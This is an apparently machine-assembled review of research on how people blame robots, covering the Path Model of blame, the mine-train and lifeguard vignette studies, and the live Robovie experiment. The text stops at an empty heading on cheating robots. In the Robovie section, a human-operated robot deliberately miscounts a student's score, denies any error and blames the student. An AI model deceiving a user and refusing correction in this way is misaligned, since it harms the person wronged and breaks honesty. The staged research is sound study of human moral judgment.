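# Vignettes and live interaction in research on blaming robots

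## What blame is and how studies of robots measure it

Psychologists and roboticists study how people blame robots by asking them to judge a robot's misdeed. Suppose a robot keeps score in a game. A player earns enough points for a cash prize, but the robot announces a total two points too low, and she doesn't get the prize. A researcher can describe this in a *text vignette*, a short written scenario about an agent that participants read and then rate. The researcher can also film the game for a *video study*, in which participants watch recordings of a robot, usually online. In a *live interaction*, the participant is the player herself, who is in the room with a physical robot and can respond to it, as people could in the Robovie experiment, on which this example is based. The miscount is the same in all three, but the player has lost a prize and can tell the robot that it is wrong. Someone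 reading the vignette has lost nothing and knows only what the writer chose to mention.

### From a broken norm to a blame judgment

Blame is a judgment that an agent is at fault for violating a norm, and it takes account of cause, intention, reasons and what the agent could have prevented. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) gives the fullest account of how people reach this judgment, called the Path Model. An earlier version, in their 2012 chapter *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, was called the step model. The steps are ordered because each one presupposes the last. For example, it makes no sense to ask whether an agent meant to do something before settling that the agent did it.

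The player must first detect that something violated a norm, here the norm that scorekeepers owe players an accurate count. If she kept no tally of her own, she may never notice the error, and then she has nothing to blame anyone for. (A vignette removes this uncertainty by telling the reader that the count was wrong.) Next she asks whether an agent caused the error. If a technician left an old score on the display, she would blame the technician rather than the robot. Malle and colleagues also require that the norm apply to the agent, and that the agent be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behavior to them. People withhold or soften blame when an infant or a seriously ill person lacks these abilities. Participants have to decide for themselves whether a scorekeeping robot has them, and they may disagree.

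The player next considers whether the robot undercounted on purpose. If she thinks it did, she considers its reasons. A robot that left out two points to save its owner the prize money has no justification, and blame is at its highest. A robot that withheld two points because it saw her cheat to get them has a reason that many people would accept, and blame drops toward the minimum.

If she thinks the robot simply got the number wrong, its reasons no longer matter, and she asks whether it should have prevented the error and whether it could have. It should have, because keeping score correctly is its job. Whether it could have depends on the details. A robot whose camera failed without warning could not have known, but one that heard the player object and had time for a recount could have caught the mistake, and she may still blame it a good deal even though the mistake was honest.

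The evidence for this ordering comes mainly from the laboratory that proposed it. In one procedure, participants read about bad events and could ask any questions they liked before deciding who or what was to blame. They asked about causes first, about intention once they knew that an agent was the cause, and about reasons once they knew that the act was intentional. In another procedure, the experimenters offered particular kinds of information, and participants most readily accepted the kind that came next in the model, even with only two seconds to respond. Other studies examined how people revise their blame. Most people who are told that "Eric broke Monica's arm" assume it was an accident. Participants took longer to revise their blame when they next learned Eric's reason for doing it than when they learned whether he could have prevented the injury, because they first had to switch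 from treating the injury as accidental to treating it as intentional.

Some researchers dispute the path account. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, argue that blame comes first, as an automatic hypothesis, and that people then revise their reading of the evidence to support it. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a published response to the 2014 theory, suggests that blame and causal reasoning adjust to each other over several rounds. Malle (2021), in the review *Moral Judgments*, replies that the evidence for the blame-first view is mostly indirect. Participants blame more when experimenters make an outcome worse or a character nastier, but they may also have inferred more carelessness or a worse motive, and those inferences would raise blame on the path account too. The disagreement matters when comparing readers with players. A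 player who has just lost money has more reason to want a culprit, and if Alicke and colleagues are right, that wish could affect what she thinks the robot intended.

Small changes of wording can also decide which branch a reader takes. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz give the case of Sharon, who took a T-shirt out of a store without paying. About 75 percent of people judge this intentional. If they are also told that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears. If they are told instead that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, it looks like an accident. The author of a vignette about the miscounting robot can change readers' judgments in the same way with one clause about a dirty lens. A player in the room with the robot has to work out what happened from what it says and does, unless someone supplies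 that explanation.

### Wrongness, responsibility and punishment

A *wrongness judgment* is a judgment that an action broke a norm, and a person can make it without blaming the agent. In *What Is an Excuse?*, Kelly (2013) starts from this distinction, treating an excused act as still wrong even though the agent is not to blame. Blame also requires more justification. Malle and colleagues point out that people will accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but won't accept someone declaring another person blameworthy without being able to say why.

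Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared these judgments directly and found that wrongness depended mainly on the agent's mental states, while blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. *Mental states*, a recent review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), describes the same pattern. People tend to say that an accidental harm was not wrong but still partly blame the person who caused it, and they judge a failed attempt to do harm to be as wrong as a successful one.

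The scorekeeper's wrongness and blame ratings can therefore differ in either direction. An honest miscount that loses the player her prize should get a low wrongness score and some blame. If the robot instead tries to cheat her of two points but also makes an error and so announces the correct total, the attempt is as wrong as if it had worked, but blame should be lower because she keeps her prize. The robot that deducts points for cheating should get less blame if people accept its reason, but it is less clear whether they would still call the deduction wrong. In 2021, Malle knew of no direct evidence on how justifications affect wrongness judgments.

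Judgments of wrongness and blame may not separate cleanly in practice. Malle's review also reports experiments in which participants gave similar ratings whether they were asked about wrongness, permissibility or blame. One explanation is that participants reinterpret a question that does not fit the case. "Wrong" normally describes intentional acts. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English, Malle found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional. A participant asked how wrong an honest miscount was may therefore rate how much the robot is to blame for it instead. This is why the wording matters, since "How wrong was the robot's behavior?" is about an act, while "How much blame does the robot deserve?" is about an agent and everything that followed from what it did.

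Some studies ask neither question and instead use a *responsibility rating*, in which participants rate how responsible the agent was. Malle and colleagues left the word out of their theory because they consider it "hopelessly equivocal". It can mean that the agent caused the event, had a duty to prevent it, is the sort of being one can judge at all, or is to blame. One earlier team told participants that moral responsibility meant being worthy of blame, and another told participants that blame meant being held morally responsible. But responsibility and blame differ when there is a good reason for the act. A robot that deducts two points on purpose is responsible for the deduction whether or not the player cheated, but it deserves blame only if she did not. Responsibility can also express credit, since a robot that counts correctly is responsible for the player's getting her prize. According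 to Malle, moral psychologists have largely given up the measure. Work on robots still mixes the two ideas, and Stedtler and Leventi (2025) state in *Who is responsible?*, a paper on robot errors, that they do not distinguish moral responsibility from blame.

*Punishment* is a sanction, something done to the offender or recommended for them. Malle and Robbins (2025) therefore list sanctions separately from judgments in *Modern Moral Psychology*. Researchers have measured punishment with proposed jail terms, deductions from another player's winnings and blasts of unpleasant noise, so the results are difficult to compare. Blame usually comes first and explains much of the punishment that people recommend, but other factors also affect punishment. Kupfer and colleagues cite work in which a more severe outcome led people to recommend a harsher penalty even when the researchers controlled for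 how negligent the agent seemed. It is also easier to recommend punishment than to carry it out. In one study that Malle describes, about 40 percent of people said they would later punish an unfair player, but far fewer did so when they had a way out. A fine or a jail term makes little sense for a robot, so a player might blame a robot severely and still see no punishment worth giving it.

### Blame that the offender can answer

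Besides being a private judgment, blame is also something people say to an offender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014) gives as a paradigm a wronged person who responds with resentment and a verbal rebuke. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), the philosopher Miranda Fricker proposes explaining the other forms of blame by starting from "Communicative Blame". *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (Ghezae, Yang and Yu, 2025) defines and measures blame as a speech act.

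When someone voices blame, the other party usually replies. Malle and colleagues cite a study of conversation in which offenders at least partly contested 95 percent of the complaints made to their faces. They also cite interviews with couples in which denials and justifications made up 65 percent of the replies to a partner's complaint. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, describe a negotiation in which the accuser and the accused settle on a level of blame and may end in remorse and forgiveness. The robot in the example could make four kinds of reply.

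- An *explanation* states why the agent acted: "I counted only the pieces on the table."
- A *justification* is an explanation that also names the norm or value the action upheld: "I left out two pieces because taking them from another player is unfair."
- An *excuse* denies that the agent meant the violation and could or should have prevented it: "My camera failed, and I had no way of knowing."
- An *apology* admits fault and expresses regret: "I miscounted, and I am sorry."

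A justification and an excuse belong to different branches of the path, so the robot cannot consistently offer both for the same act. "I didn't mean to" is a weak excuse by itself, because it only leads the player to ask why the robot was not more careful.

A rating scale records none of this exchange. Briggs gives the typical item in the robotics paper *Blame, What is it Good For?*. After reading about a transgression, the participant answers "How much do you blame Bob?" on a scale from 1, minimal blame, to 9, maximum blame. Briggs objects that the number combines several judgments of Bob's character into one. A player who thinks the robot is dishonest and a player who thinks it has poor eyesight might both circle 6, though they would treat it differently in the next game. Malle and colleagues add that, outside experiments, people show how much they blame someone through their choice of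 words, their tone and what they do next, and that their field has no good way to convert these into points on a scale.

A private score can also be higher than the blame a person expresses, because people do not voice all the blame they feel. According to Voiklis and Malle, judging someone and criticizing them are separated by a further decision, and a person's role or fear of retaliation can keep them from speaking. In *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* (2022), Malle and colleagues argue that blaming burdens everyone involved, which puts pressure on critics to be accurate and fair, and that this pressure weakens when the critic is anonymous or the interaction is online. They are writing about criticism between people, but someone who rates a robot in an online survey is both anonymous and online, and nobody will ask them to defend the rating.

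### What a change of format changes

A live study differs from a vignette study in several ways at once. One is *copresence*, which means being in the same physical space as the robot, whether or not the participant interacts with it. A bystander who watches the robot miscount someone else's points is copresent but has lost nothing and had no turn to speak. The player whose points are miscounted is copresent, has lost points and has the chance to object. If her blame score differs from a vignette reader's, a researcher cannot tell from the difference alone which of these three factors produced it.

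Live studies often use a *Wizard of Oz* procedure, in which a hidden operator controls a robot that appears to act by itself. The operator can make the robot commit the same error at the same moment for every participant and choose a fitting reply when a participant protests. Participants judge a robot that seems to have made the error on its own.

*Ecological validity* is how closely the situation in a study resembles the real situations its conclusions are about. Kupfer and colleagues note that most experiments on moral judgment use simplified material such as written vignettes, cartoons and puppets, whereas real wrongdoing is often subtle and ambiguous, especially in the signs of what the wrongdoer intended. They expect that reading those signs takes more effort outside the laboratory and that intentions may therefore affect moral judgments less there. If so, a vignette that states the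 robot's intention outright could make intention look more important than it would be to a player who had to guess it.

A *conceptual replication* tests an earlier finding with a changed procedure, setting or sample. An example would be staging the miscount in a laboratory after an online study of the written version. If the results agree, the finding has held up in a second format. A disagreement is harder to interpret because the original result may have been a fluke, or it may hold for readers but not for players, and the second study alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

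## How text vignettes produce blame scores, and what they have found

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) point out in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that most experiments on how people judge a robot's moral decisions use dilemmas, in which every option open to the robot breaks some norm. Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues introduced one such dilemma, about a runaway train in a coal mine, in 2015. They have since tried it with drawings, with other wordings and in two countries, so it is a good case for examining how a text produces a blame score and how much the score depends on the text.

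### The runaway mine train

Participants read the story in a web browser, one paragraph at a time. In a coal mine, "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rail control system when it spots four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will crash into a massive wall and kill them. If the robot switches the train onto a side rail, the train will slow down and the four will survive, but it will kill a single miner working there with a headset on. Other participants read the same story with "a repairman" in place of the robot.

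Before participants learn what the agent decides, the researchers ask them whether it is morally permissible to switch the train, and why. In the last paragraph, the agent decides either to switch the train or not to. Participants then rate how much blame the agent deserves for that decision on a slider from "No blame at all" to "The most blame possible", and type a reason for their answer.

Two agents and two decisions make four versions, and each participant reads only one. The blame score for a robot that does nothing is therefore one group's average slider position, and the score for a repairman who does nothing is another group's. Scheutz and Malle value the design because it allows a direct comparison of what people expect from humans and from robots, though no participant makes that comparison. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of human and AI pilots in the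 United States, Japan and Germany, proposes having each participant judge both agents, because judgments of blame and responsibility are open to bias and this arrangement tends to reduce it.

The 2015 study consisted of two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. People blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for doing nothing, even though they generally thought he was permitted to switch it. When the agent did nothing, they blamed the robot more than the repairman, a difference called the human-robot asymmetry in blame. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, the 2016 follow-up by Malle and Scheutz, reports that about 30 percent of participants dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of the others gave the same kinds of reasons for both agents, such as how many people lived or died and whether the agent had a choice.

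Malle's group also concluded in 2015 that people expect robots, more than humans, to make the sacrifice, but the evidence for this is weaker. Komatsu and colleagues reanalyzed the permissibility answers of 127 participants from the first experiment and found that 73.5 percent would permit the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4 percent for the human. If people held both agents to the same norm, a gap at least that large would still appear about a third of the time (p = .36). Later American replications found no difference in norms, while the asymmetry in blame has held up better.

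### How large the asymmetry is, and what shape it has

The 2016 and 2021 papers give the average blame ratings. Malle and Scheutz ran three experiments with 633, 941 and 423 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Komatsu and colleagues first tested 503 users of a Japanese crowdsourcing site, then ran the study in Japan and the United States at the same time. The third 2016 experiment and the second 2021 experiment changed the sacrifice slightly, so that the agent had to open a chute and drop a heavy load onto the tracks, killing a miner. The table leaves out the second 2016 experiment, which failed to reproduce the asymmetry. Where an experiment used pictures, the robot figures in the table are for a mechanical-looking robot.

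| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first (pictures) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 2016, third (text only) | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 2016, third (one picture) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| 2021, first (Japan) | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| 2021, second (Japan and US) | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, a robot that does nothing gets more blame than a human who does nothing, by 3.6 to 9.4 points. Malle and Scheutz describe the asymmetry more strongly, as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action. That is true of the two rows with pictures, but in both 2021 experiments people blamed the robot more for acting, as they did the human.

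The gap when both agents act also varies. In 2016 participants blamed the human far more than the robot for making the sacrifice, and in 2021 they blamed the two about equally. This is probably partly because the researchers treated people who refused to blame a machine differently. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5 percent of those who read about an artificial agent wrote that it was not a proper target of blame, and many of them set the slider to zero. The 2016 averages in the table include these people, whereas Komatsu and colleagues removed them. Participants may choose zero because they think the robot chose well or because they think nobody can blame a machine, and only their typed reasons distinguish the two. When Malle and Scheutz excluded the refusers from the first 2016 experiment, the asymmetry remained, but the level of blame for the robot depends on whether they are included.

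Fewer people refuse to judge an artificial agent when asked whether its act was wrong. In the same experiment, only 16.9 percent did. But wrongness judgments did not show the asymmetry in any of the three 2016 experiments. Malle and Scheutz think this is partly because the dilemma offers a good reason for either decision, so people hesitate to call either wrong.

In the simultaneous experiment, 18.7 percent of Japanese participants and 25.1 percent of Americans rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment. Americans gave more blame overall, with an average of 36.5 against 26.6. The asymmetry did not differ reliably between the two countries, although it was not statistically significant in the American sample alone. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 who took part as coursework, while the Americans were paid workers with an average age of about 37, so age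 or motivation could account for some of the apparent cultural differences.

Komatsu and colleagues also looked separately at people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. These people had the clearest reason to see inaction as a violation, and they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, about half a standard deviation. Averages over all participants therefore probably understate how differently people blame the two agents once they think the agent should have acted.

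### Saving more lives, or simply doing something

One explanation for the asymmetry is that people want robots to be utilitarian, which in this research means choosing whatever saves the most lives. The mine train story can't test this by itself, because the choice that saves more lives is also the only one that requires the agent to act. People might blame the idle robot for letting four miners die instead of one, or for standing by during an emergency.

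Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how easily people can imagine the agent's reasons. Most people can imagine a repairman who cannot bring himself to kill someone, and they find his reluctance understandable. A robot's reluctance is harder to imagine and therefore harder to justify. This would explain why people blame the two agents differently while holding them to the same norm. It is still a conjecture because these experiments did not vary how easily readers could imagine the agent's thinking.

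In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) used a story in which inaction is not an option. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters, and both choices require it to act. Participants rated five statements about the decision, such as "The decision is irresponsible", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average measures moral approval, which is closer to a wrongness judgment than to blame.

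In the first experiment, with 216 Finnish speakers, people approved of the robot's decision about one point less when it saved the two motorboaters than when it saved the one fisherman. For the human lifeguard the difference was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. The robot result is the opposite of what we would expect if people generally wanted robots to be utilitarian. When the researchers later made all the victims equally innocent or equally guilty, the preference reversed. In another experiment, with 446 participants, approval depended heavily on whether the lifeguard saved the fisherman or a culpable motorboater, but not reliably on whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot.

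Seven of the eight studies in the series had 3,752 participants in total, and the other was a web survey of about 19,000 people that found the original pattern again. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever norm stands out in a story. By this explanation, the mine train robot gets extra blame because the number of lives stands out when the choice is between four miners and one and nobody is at fault. The explanation fits both stories, but participants in the lifeguard experiments did not rate blame.

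### Changing a phrase, a picture or a label

Changing a single phrase can make the mine train asymmetry disappear. In the first 2016 experiment, half of the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read about directing the train "toward the single miner". The asymmetry was clear with the first wording (p = .014) but disappeared with the second. Both wordings described the same facts, but the second drew attention to the person who would die.

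Pictures may also affect blame. Malle and Scheutz commissioned drawings of four agents: a stationary AI, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot and a man. The story was worded identically for the two robots. Participants gave the mechanical robot 7.4 points more blame for inaction than for action. They gave the humanoid robot 10.3 points less blame for inaction than for action, similar to the pattern for the man. Malle and Scheutz concluded that people treat a robot more like a human once it looks like one.

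This conclusion is less secure than it sounds. When the researchers compared the two robots directly, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11). In the second experiment, with 941 participants, people blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for not acting, and Malle and Scheutz call the result a failure to replicate. The third experiment again found a difference between the mechanical robot and the man, though a weak one (p = .08), and again found none between the humanoid robot and the man. The idea also doesn't explain why participants blamed the stationary AI, which looked least like a person, in much the same pattern as the man. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no clear picture of an "AI" and fall back on how they would judge anyone.

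Two later results make the effect of appearance harder to interpret. Komatsu and colleagues showed readers six robots and asked which one they had been imagining. Their choices had no relation to how much they blamed the robot. Sundvall and colleagues described the lifeguard as either an android or a floating drone, and varied whether it could think independently like a human. Participants were harsher on the android than on a human for saving the motorboaters, whether or not it had this ability. They were harsher on the drone only when it did. So in the lifeguard story, judgments of the more humanlike robots differed more from judgments of humans. These findings do not refute the 2016 result, because the stories, the measures and the ways of conveying appearance all differ. But they give little reason to expect that a humanlike robot will always get humanlike blame.

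Dilemmas also tell readers outright that the robot made a choice. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested whether people blame robots when the text mentions no choice. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents. In one, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod impales the worker's shoulder. Some readers were told that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others that "a fabrication machine" was. Each of the 145 participants read eight accounts, four about robots and four about machines.

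Participants blamed the robots more than the machines, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and a second experiment with 143 people found a difference of 0.35. Participants also attributed more agency (abilities such as self-control) to the robots, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. They attributed almost no capacity for feeling to either. The blame score averaged ratings of three statements, one of which was that the robot or machine had caused the accident, so some of the difference may concern cause rather than fault. The labels also differed in the word "autonomous", which tells the reader something about how the device works, so comparing "robot" with "machine" alone might give a smaller effect.

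*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025), by O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, reports seven vignette experiments on describing robots in mental terms. The experiments varied whether a robot's or a human's action had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants rated it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not consider the bad ones more intentional. For humans, ratings of both responsibility and intentionality were higher when the consequences were bad.

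When the researchers removed the mental terms and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. Participants attributed more intention and more praise for good consequences than for bad ones, to both robots and humans. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people assume the best about an agent unless they read about a culpable state of mind. But the researchers changed the descriptions and the question together, so the clearer question may explain some of the reversal.

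### What the robot knew

An author can influence blame most directly by stating what the agent knew. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, did this with a story in which Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". The next sentence reads either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". The season is then either dry, and many people in the area become seriously ill, or rainy, and nobody does. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions and rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7.

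Knowledge had by far the largest effect, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4 percent for the kind of agent. Participants considered the action about equally wrong whether a person, a company or a robot had done it, and were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the person did. Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information", but participants did not prefer these for the robot. In this experiment, readers largely accepted the state of mind that the text gave the robot.

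*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomized experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The farm story results do not fit easily with this well-known generalization, because knowledge strongly affected how much people blamed the robot, and a worse outcome did not increase that blame.

Stuart and Kneer found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which they call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when real harm occurs, people want to find a human who can answer for it. The experiment could not test this explanation because it included no question about blame for the farming company that used the robot. The effect is also statistically fragile. It was just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) but was not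 significant when the robot did not know (p = .078), and only 181 participants read about the robot.

Kneer and Stuart used the farm again in a companion experiment with 347 participants, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, and found no reliable effect of the outcome on blame for the robot. Blame did vary with how sophisticated the robot was in the text. The simplest robot had concepts such as potato and dollar, but not pollution or human health. A more advanced robot had those concepts as well and could form hypotheses about what people think. A third also had something analogous to emotions. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no further difference. They judged the action about equally wrong in all three cases.

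In every version, the robot was aware of a 20 percent chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater. So readers of the simplest version had to imagine a robot that was aware of a risk of pollution but had no concept of pollution. They mostly resolved this by denying that the robot knew it was putting people's health at risk.

Kneer and Stuart also asked about the company that owned the robot. They conclude that people shift blame from the owner to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated, but their evidence for blame itself is borderline (p = .055). Dawtry and Callan found no such shift. In their third experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its machine gun in a raid in which a civilian girl was fatally wounded. When the text gave the robot better sensors and less human oversight, blame for the robot rose from 2.95 to 3.53 on a seven-point scale.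 Blame for the commanding officer stayed at about 5.0, and blame for the operator did not change reliably. Participants still blamed the humans more than the robot.

### Why researchers use vignettes

Malle and Scheutz use written stories because a laboratory cannot let four miners die or poison a town's groundwater. They add that live experiments remain feasible for minor wrongs such as cheating. A laboratory can, for example, stage a scorekeeping error that makes a player lose her prize. Written stories can also describe robots that do not exist yet, as many of the robots in question do not. One sentence is enough to give a fictional repair robot the ability to weigh lives, which engineers might need years to build and might not achieve.

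Text also lets researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same, as with the phrase about the single miner. This is much harder with physical robots, because swapping one model for another changes size, voice, movement and much else at once. Malle and Scheutz call live experiments that vary appearance systematically "exceedingly difficult to conduct".

Text vignettes are also cheap to run. Malle and Scheutz paid 50 cents per participant, or about $1,000 for the 1,997 people in their three experiments. Large samples matter because the effects are small. Across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, the asymmetry had an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.25, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Sundvall and colleagues ran one of their lifeguard experiments in a room at a Helsinki library, where participants read the story on notebook computers for vouchers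 worth 10 euros. With 186 usable participants, the experiment had a 17 percent chance of detecting a small difference between agents. A later experiment in the series, with 912 participants, had a 98 percent chance. The researchers cite the practical and economic burden of running a physical laboratory as one limit on the smaller sample, even though the experiment didn't need a robot.

Text vignettes are cheap and give researchers exact control, but participants also respond to details that the researchers may not care about. Malle and Scheutz report that their online participants were surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the story and that the order of the questions affected the answers. A large sample gives a precise estimate of how people respond to one text, but it does not show that they would respond the same way to another text about the same event. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive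 Dispositions* therefore calls for tests with other scenarios.

### What the reader has to imagine

When the mine train story has no picture, readers have to imagine the robot's body. When Komatsu and colleagues asked, every Japanese participant and about 90 percent of the Americans said they had imagined one of the six robots offered as choices, and the Japanese more often chose machine-like ones. Readers also have to imagine the noise, the time pressure and the miners.

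In the vignette, by contrast, readers are told what is in the robot's mind. The robot "recognizes" that the four miners will die and then "decides" not to switch the train. A witness in a real mine would have to infer both. If a repair robot stood beside the switch while the train went past, the witness could not tell whether it had chosen to spare the single miner, had failed to detect the train or had frozen. On the path account, the robot's reasons would matter only in the first case. The main finding of the mine train studies concerns a robot that decides not to act, and an onlooker cannot see that decision.

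Dawtry and Callan note that most actual injuries involving robots happen in industrial settings, through unsafe working practices, human error or mechanical faults, and that it would often be unclear whether a robot's choice had anything to do with the harm. Kneer and Stuart suggest that people may attribute guilty states of mind to AI systems because experimenters, themselves included, describe those systems in ways that suggest something close to human agency. A physical robot could announce its decision, but people would have to decide whether to believe it.

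## Live experiments in which a robot wrongs the participant

For *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. A researcher controlled the robot from another room, a method known as Wizard of Oz. At the end of each session, Robovie misreported the participant's score in a game and so kept them from winning $20, though the participant had good reason not to believe the score.

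### How Robovie withheld the prize

*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) contains the robot's script. Robovie greeted each student by name, asked for a handshake, talked about bonsai trees and complimented the student's shoes. Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that 92 percent of the students talked to Robovie in ways that went beyond ordinary politeness. When the robot told one student it would wear shoes like theirs if it had feet, the student answered that it might get feet soon.

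During the tour, every student watched the experimenter contradict Robovie about who had planted the trees. Robovie insisted, and the experimenter admitted to having misremembered. This happened before any student argued with the robot.

The game was a scavenger hunt. Each student picked a card listing 20 items and had two minutes to find at least seven of them, calling each one out and crossing it off. The experimenter left the room before the game began. The researchers had made the hunt easy enough for everyone to win, and according to the University of Washington's news release *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), all the students found the seven items they needed. Robovie told them they had found five. The students could check this count against their marked cards and notice that something was wrong, which is the first step toward blame.

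Robovie's next words depended on how the student reacted. If the student objected, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." If the student kept objecting, it said they had seemed nervous during the game and added, "I am responsible for making this judgment." When students asked which items it had counted, it said it had kept track only of the number. When they asked for the experimenter, it said there was no need. If students accepted the score, Robovie asked whether they were upset and told them that most people win, but not all. A second experimenter came in when the two had settled the matter or were repeating themselves, when the student raised their voice in anger, or after ten seconds of silence.

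### What the students said to the robot

Most students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, co-author Heather Gary said in the University of Washington release. In one argument, which Time magazine partly transcribed from a video, the student first told Robovie it was wrong. When Robovie repeated that it had counted only five items, the student accused it of lying and said they had named every item.

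Kahn and colleagues sorted what students said into three groups. Some did not object and said things like "It's ok." Others objected without accusing the robot. They asked if it was sure, went through the items one by one, or tried to bargain by offering to play again. A third group made accusations such as "You're lying!" and "I think you rigged the test."

Kahn and colleagues counted a remark as an accusation only if it claimed that Robovie was misleading the student on purpose. On the path account of blame, students who made such remarks had judged that the robot acted intentionally. But people also blame agents for carelessness, and a student who thought Robovie should have listened better would have been placed in the non-accusing group, along with one who was merely puzzled. Kahn and colleagues also put "You're one stubborn robot!" in that group. The number of accusations therefore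 probably understates how many students blamed the robot.

The researchers also coded whether students looked around for a human, held the marked card where Robovie could see it, moved closer or turned away. Some students looked for someone with more authority. One told Robovie, "I'll take your word for it," and then announced a plan to talk to "the lady". Others, as they left, thanked the robot for playing with them. They could have been polite and still held something against it, so a researcher with only the recordings would have had to guess what they thought.

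### What they told the interviewer

After the game, each student had a 50-minute interview. The interviewer asked how responsible Robovie was on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately how accountable it was. Students also rated the responsibility and accountability of a person who had done what Robovie did, and of a vending machine that failed to give the right change. Twenty-six of the 40 students (65%) held Robovie at least somewhat morally accountable. As a group, they held it less accountable than the person and more accountable than the vending machine.

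The news release reports this result as 65 percent saying Robovie was "to blame", but the researchers' word was "accountability". The two are close, and some students treated them as the same. One said that "if I were placing blame" Robovie would get a six or seven. But Kahn and colleagues coded the students' reasons using a single category for responsibility, blameworthiness, answerability and liability, although a person can be answerable for an error without being much at fault for it. One student, apparently rating the human scorekeeper, also separated accountability from responsibility, giving a three or four for responsibility and a six or seven for accountability.

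Some students who excused the robot said that it only did what its programming allowed. Others thought they might not have spoken loudly enough or that the robot had not picked up the signal. These doubts were reasonable, since the students had just met the robot and knew nothing about its hearing.

Three features of the design make the 65 percent hard to interpret. First, when students objected, Robovie told them that it was responsible, shortly before an interviewer asked them how responsible it was. Some may have repeated what they had heard. Second, the robot not only miscounted but also denied any possibility of error and suggested that the student was at fault. A student who gave it a six may have been blaming it for the argument as much as for the score. Third, the students who argued most heard the most denials, so students did not all judge the same behavior. Researchers using vignettes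 could compare a version in which the robot only miscounts with one in which it also refuses to listen.

The ranking of the robot between the person and the vending machine has another weakness. Students had met Robovie but only imagined the other two, so the study compared a live experience with what were in effect two short vignettes. If living through a wrong makes people blame more, students would have held a real human scorekeeper even more accountable than the imagined one, and the gap between Robovie and the vending machine might have been smaller if the machine had really kept their change.

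The interview also shows that accountability is different from trust. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that, after Robovie had cost them $20, 63 percent of the students said they could generally trust it and 78 percent said they would forgive it if it upset them. If all 40 students answered the questions about accountability and trust, at least 11 held the robot accountable and also said they could trust it.

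According to Ackerman, half of the students thought Robovie was conscious, while only about 30 percent thought it had emotions. One student told the interviewer that Robovie had free will because it "chose to fail me" and nobody had told it to. In fact, the researchers had scripted the decision. At the end of the interview, the researchers asked students whether they thought a person was controlling Robovie, then told them that someone was.

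That belief probably matters. Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed people a video of someone working with Robovie on a creative task. Viewers who read that the robot generated its own behavior attributed more agency to it than those who read that a person controlled it, and this greater agency accounted for the extra credit they gave it. Gary asked about credit, not blame, but a student who suspected a hidden operator could have blamed the operator instead of Robovie.

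### Robots that cheat at rock-paper-scissors

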